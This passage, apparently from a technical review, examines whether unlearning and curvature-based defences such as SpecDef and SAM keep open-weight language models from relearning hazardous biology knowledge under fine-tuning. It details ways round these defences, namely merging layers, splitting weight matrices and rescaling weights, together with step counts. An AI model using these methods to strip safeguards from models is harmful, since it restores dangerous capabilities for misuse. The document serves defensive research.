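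Rosati and colleagues found a similar range with a frozen language model of 160 million weights and a small trainable addition whose output was zero for every input. Learning to classify news took a median of one update, 306 updates, or more than the 500 allowed, depending on the scale of a fixed matrix in that addition. Adjusting the learning rate to match the scale would have made recovery equally fast at every scale except exactly zero.

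Removal can still be worthwhile despite these results, which all concern an attacker whose training data contain the answers. Deeb and Roger's test covers an attacker who doesn't have the answers, and who can't recover a fact that is in neither the weights nor the training data. Removing a fact that nobody could infer forces the attacker to find it elsewhere, but doesn't determine how many updates the model will need to learn the fact once the attacker has found it.

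An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a small text classifier, offers some evidence on whether never learning something protects better than unlearning it. A version that learned to distinguish two categories of news and then unlearned the distinction needed 252 updates on average to recover it. Another version that had never received this training needed only 75. The comparison is imperfect because the second version was also much worse at the categories the first had kept. For one unlearned model, rescaling the queries and keys cut recovery from 280 updates to 25.

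The order of training can also affect how long recovery takes. Suppose a one-weight model starts at zero and trains with a step size of 0.5 on one harmful example, whose label is $+1$ or $-1$, and ten harmless examples labelled 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at plus or minus 0.5. If it comes first, the harmless examples shrink the weight to about 0.0005. The weight's sign still reveals the label, so both models contain the same information. But an attack with a step size of 0.1 needs 12 updates to reach a loss of 0.01 when the harmful example came last, and 19 when it came first. In experiments with the 160-million-weight language model, recovery also tended to take longer when the target material came earlier in training.

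### Making the loss too steep to train on

If information does not determine recovery time, a defender could try to control the training process directly. In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues did this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* by increasing curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature. A defender who raises $L$ enough forces the attacker to take tiny steps, and many language models learn nothing useful at learning rates below about 0.000001.

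They prove that a single weight matrix can raise the curvature of the whole model. Parts of the Hessian have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is one of the model's weight matrices. For such a part,

$$\sigma_{\max}(H)\;\geq\;c\,\sigma_{\max}(B)\quad\text{with}\quad c=\cos\omega_1\cos\omega_2\;\sigma_i(A)\,\sigma_j(C)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The term $c$ combines one singular value of $A$ and one of $C$ with two angles, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. The singular values are chosen to make the bound as strong as possible, and the angles measure how well the three matrices line up. Unless the matrices are nearly perpendicular, increasing $\sigma_{\max}(B)$ makes the loss steeper.

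SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$, and adds a layer beside each matrix to cancel the effect on the outputs. With $\alpha=10{,}000$ in five layers of an unlearned Llama model, fine-tuning on WMDP biology at five learning rates ruined the model within about ten steps. MMLU scores changed by less than a point in tests with $\alpha$ as high as a billion. SpecDef makes the model hard to train on anything, so it also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

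The proof establishes high curvature but not a minimum recovery time. The convergence theorems that Rosati and colleagues cite give a number of steps that is always enough for a function with a given $L$. A larger $L$ raises that number, but a particular attack may need far fewer steps.

An attacker who knows about the defence has cheaper options than enduring it. The simplest is to merge each inserted layer with its neighbour, which restores the original weights, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef does not prevent this. They also prove that a more general attack works even if the defender hides the change. The attacker splits each enlarged matrix into a product of $k$ matrices that share the stretching equally. If $M$ is the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers, then

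$$M\;\rightarrow\;M^{1/k}\quad\text{with at most }(k-1)\,n\text{ extra layers}$$

Splitting a matrix with a singular value of a million into three factors leaves no singular value above 100. The defender can freely multiply $\alpha$ by a thousand, but the attacker then needs only a few more layers. When the defence covered one layer of the Llama model, one extra layer undid $\alpha=10^5$ and three undid $\alpha=10^9$. When it covered every layer of a model with 360 million weights, undoing $\alpha=10^7$ made the model about ten times larger and raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which a home computer can still handle.

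Another theorem extends this result beyond SpecDef. If the inputs have limited size and the activation functions are well behaved, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so every defence that relies on raising it this way is vulnerable to the splitting attack. Rosati and colleagues conclude that curvature can help prevent accidental damage to safeguards but cannot provide security against a capable attacker.

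### Whether flatness protects

Sharpness-aware unlearning (SAM) tries to make the forget loss flat around the released weights, the opposite of SpecDef's aim. The February paper tested SAM against attacks of up to 510 steps, compared with 60 in the original WMDP tests. The table gives the average number of steps needed to exceed 60% accuracy on WMDP biology, or the final accuracy if the attack did not exceed 60%.

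| Model | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | Not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO + SAM | Not reached (45.6%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | – | – | Not reached (47.6%) | 126 |

The original Llama started at 48.2%, so even a model with its knowledge intact needed some training to pass 60%. Adding SAM to NPO delayed recovery by at most 17 steps at the three higher learning rates. The filtered model was the most resistant at the learning rates where the researchers tested it, but it is a different model from Llama, so the comparison is loose. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it did not pass 60% in the full 510 steps, but it did so after about 200 when the attacker averaged each update over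 more examples.

Rosati and colleagues then examined why the older defences resist attack. None of these defences had unusually large singular values, so they do not work like SpecDef. In successful defences, the attacker's gradient often started large and then became very small, while the loss stopped improving. This suggests that the defences had made the loss flat in the directions the attacker needed.

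To test this, they used SpecDef as an attack, with $\alpha$ set to only 10 to make the loss slightly steeper. Seven defended models, including RMU, TAR and NPO with SAM, had each withstood 510 steps. After this change, six passed 60% in 23 to 196 steps on average. TAR reached 51% on average, and at least one of its runs damaged the model. The undefended model also learned faster, needing 20 steps instead of 100, so part of the effect is unrelated to the defences.

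Flatness and steepness can both slow an attacker, as a loss with two directions shows. Let the curvature be $h$ in the direction the attacker needs and $L$ in the steepest direction. With a safe step size of $1/L$, each update removes a fraction $h/L$ of the error in the needed direction. Removing 99% of it takes roughly

$$4.6\times\frac{L}{h}\;\text{steps}$$

when $h$ is much smaller than $L$. With $L=1$ and $h=0.01$, this is about 460 steps. SAM tries to reduce $h$, while SpecDef increases $L$. If a defence makes both equal to 0.01, the attacker can use a step size of 100 and finish in one update.

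The two claims therefore conflict only if flatness means that the loss is flat in every direction. Flatness in the direction of the forgotten knowledge can slow an attacker as long as something else keeps the step size small. Rosati and colleagues suggest that controlling which directions are flat might offer some resistance. But rescaling can change the ratio $L/h$ without changing the model's outputs, so neither kind of defence is secure against an attacker who rescales the weights before training.

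### What a guarantee would have to specify

A guarantee has to describe the attacker's preparation as well as the training. Rosati and colleagues' October definition counts only optimisation updates, so a claim about the total computation an attack needs must also state which rescalings, merged layers or added layers the attacker may use, and how much computation they take. A guarantee that allows none of them would exclude some of the known attacks that need the least computation.

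The guarantee must define the training budget just as precisely, by specifying which weights the attacker can train, which optimisers and learning rates they can use, how much data they have, and whether those data contain the missing answers. Ten thousand steps on scientific papers and 293 updates on exam questions test a model in different ways. Because an attacker can keep the best of many runs, the guarantee must also limit the probability that any run succeeds, not just the average loss.

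It must also define success, for example as reaching a stated accuracy on questions not in the training data while keeping a stated share of the model's general ability.

The proof would then have to limit how much progress any permitted attack can make over its whole course. Measuring the gradient or curvature of the released model is not enough, because both change as the attacker trains. One could study attacks whose speed does not depend on how the weights are scaled, such as natural gradient descent, which measures each step by its effect on the model's predictions. Rosati and colleagues leave that case open. A bound for such attacks would remove the rescaling problem, but it would still cover only fine-tuning. A user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead.
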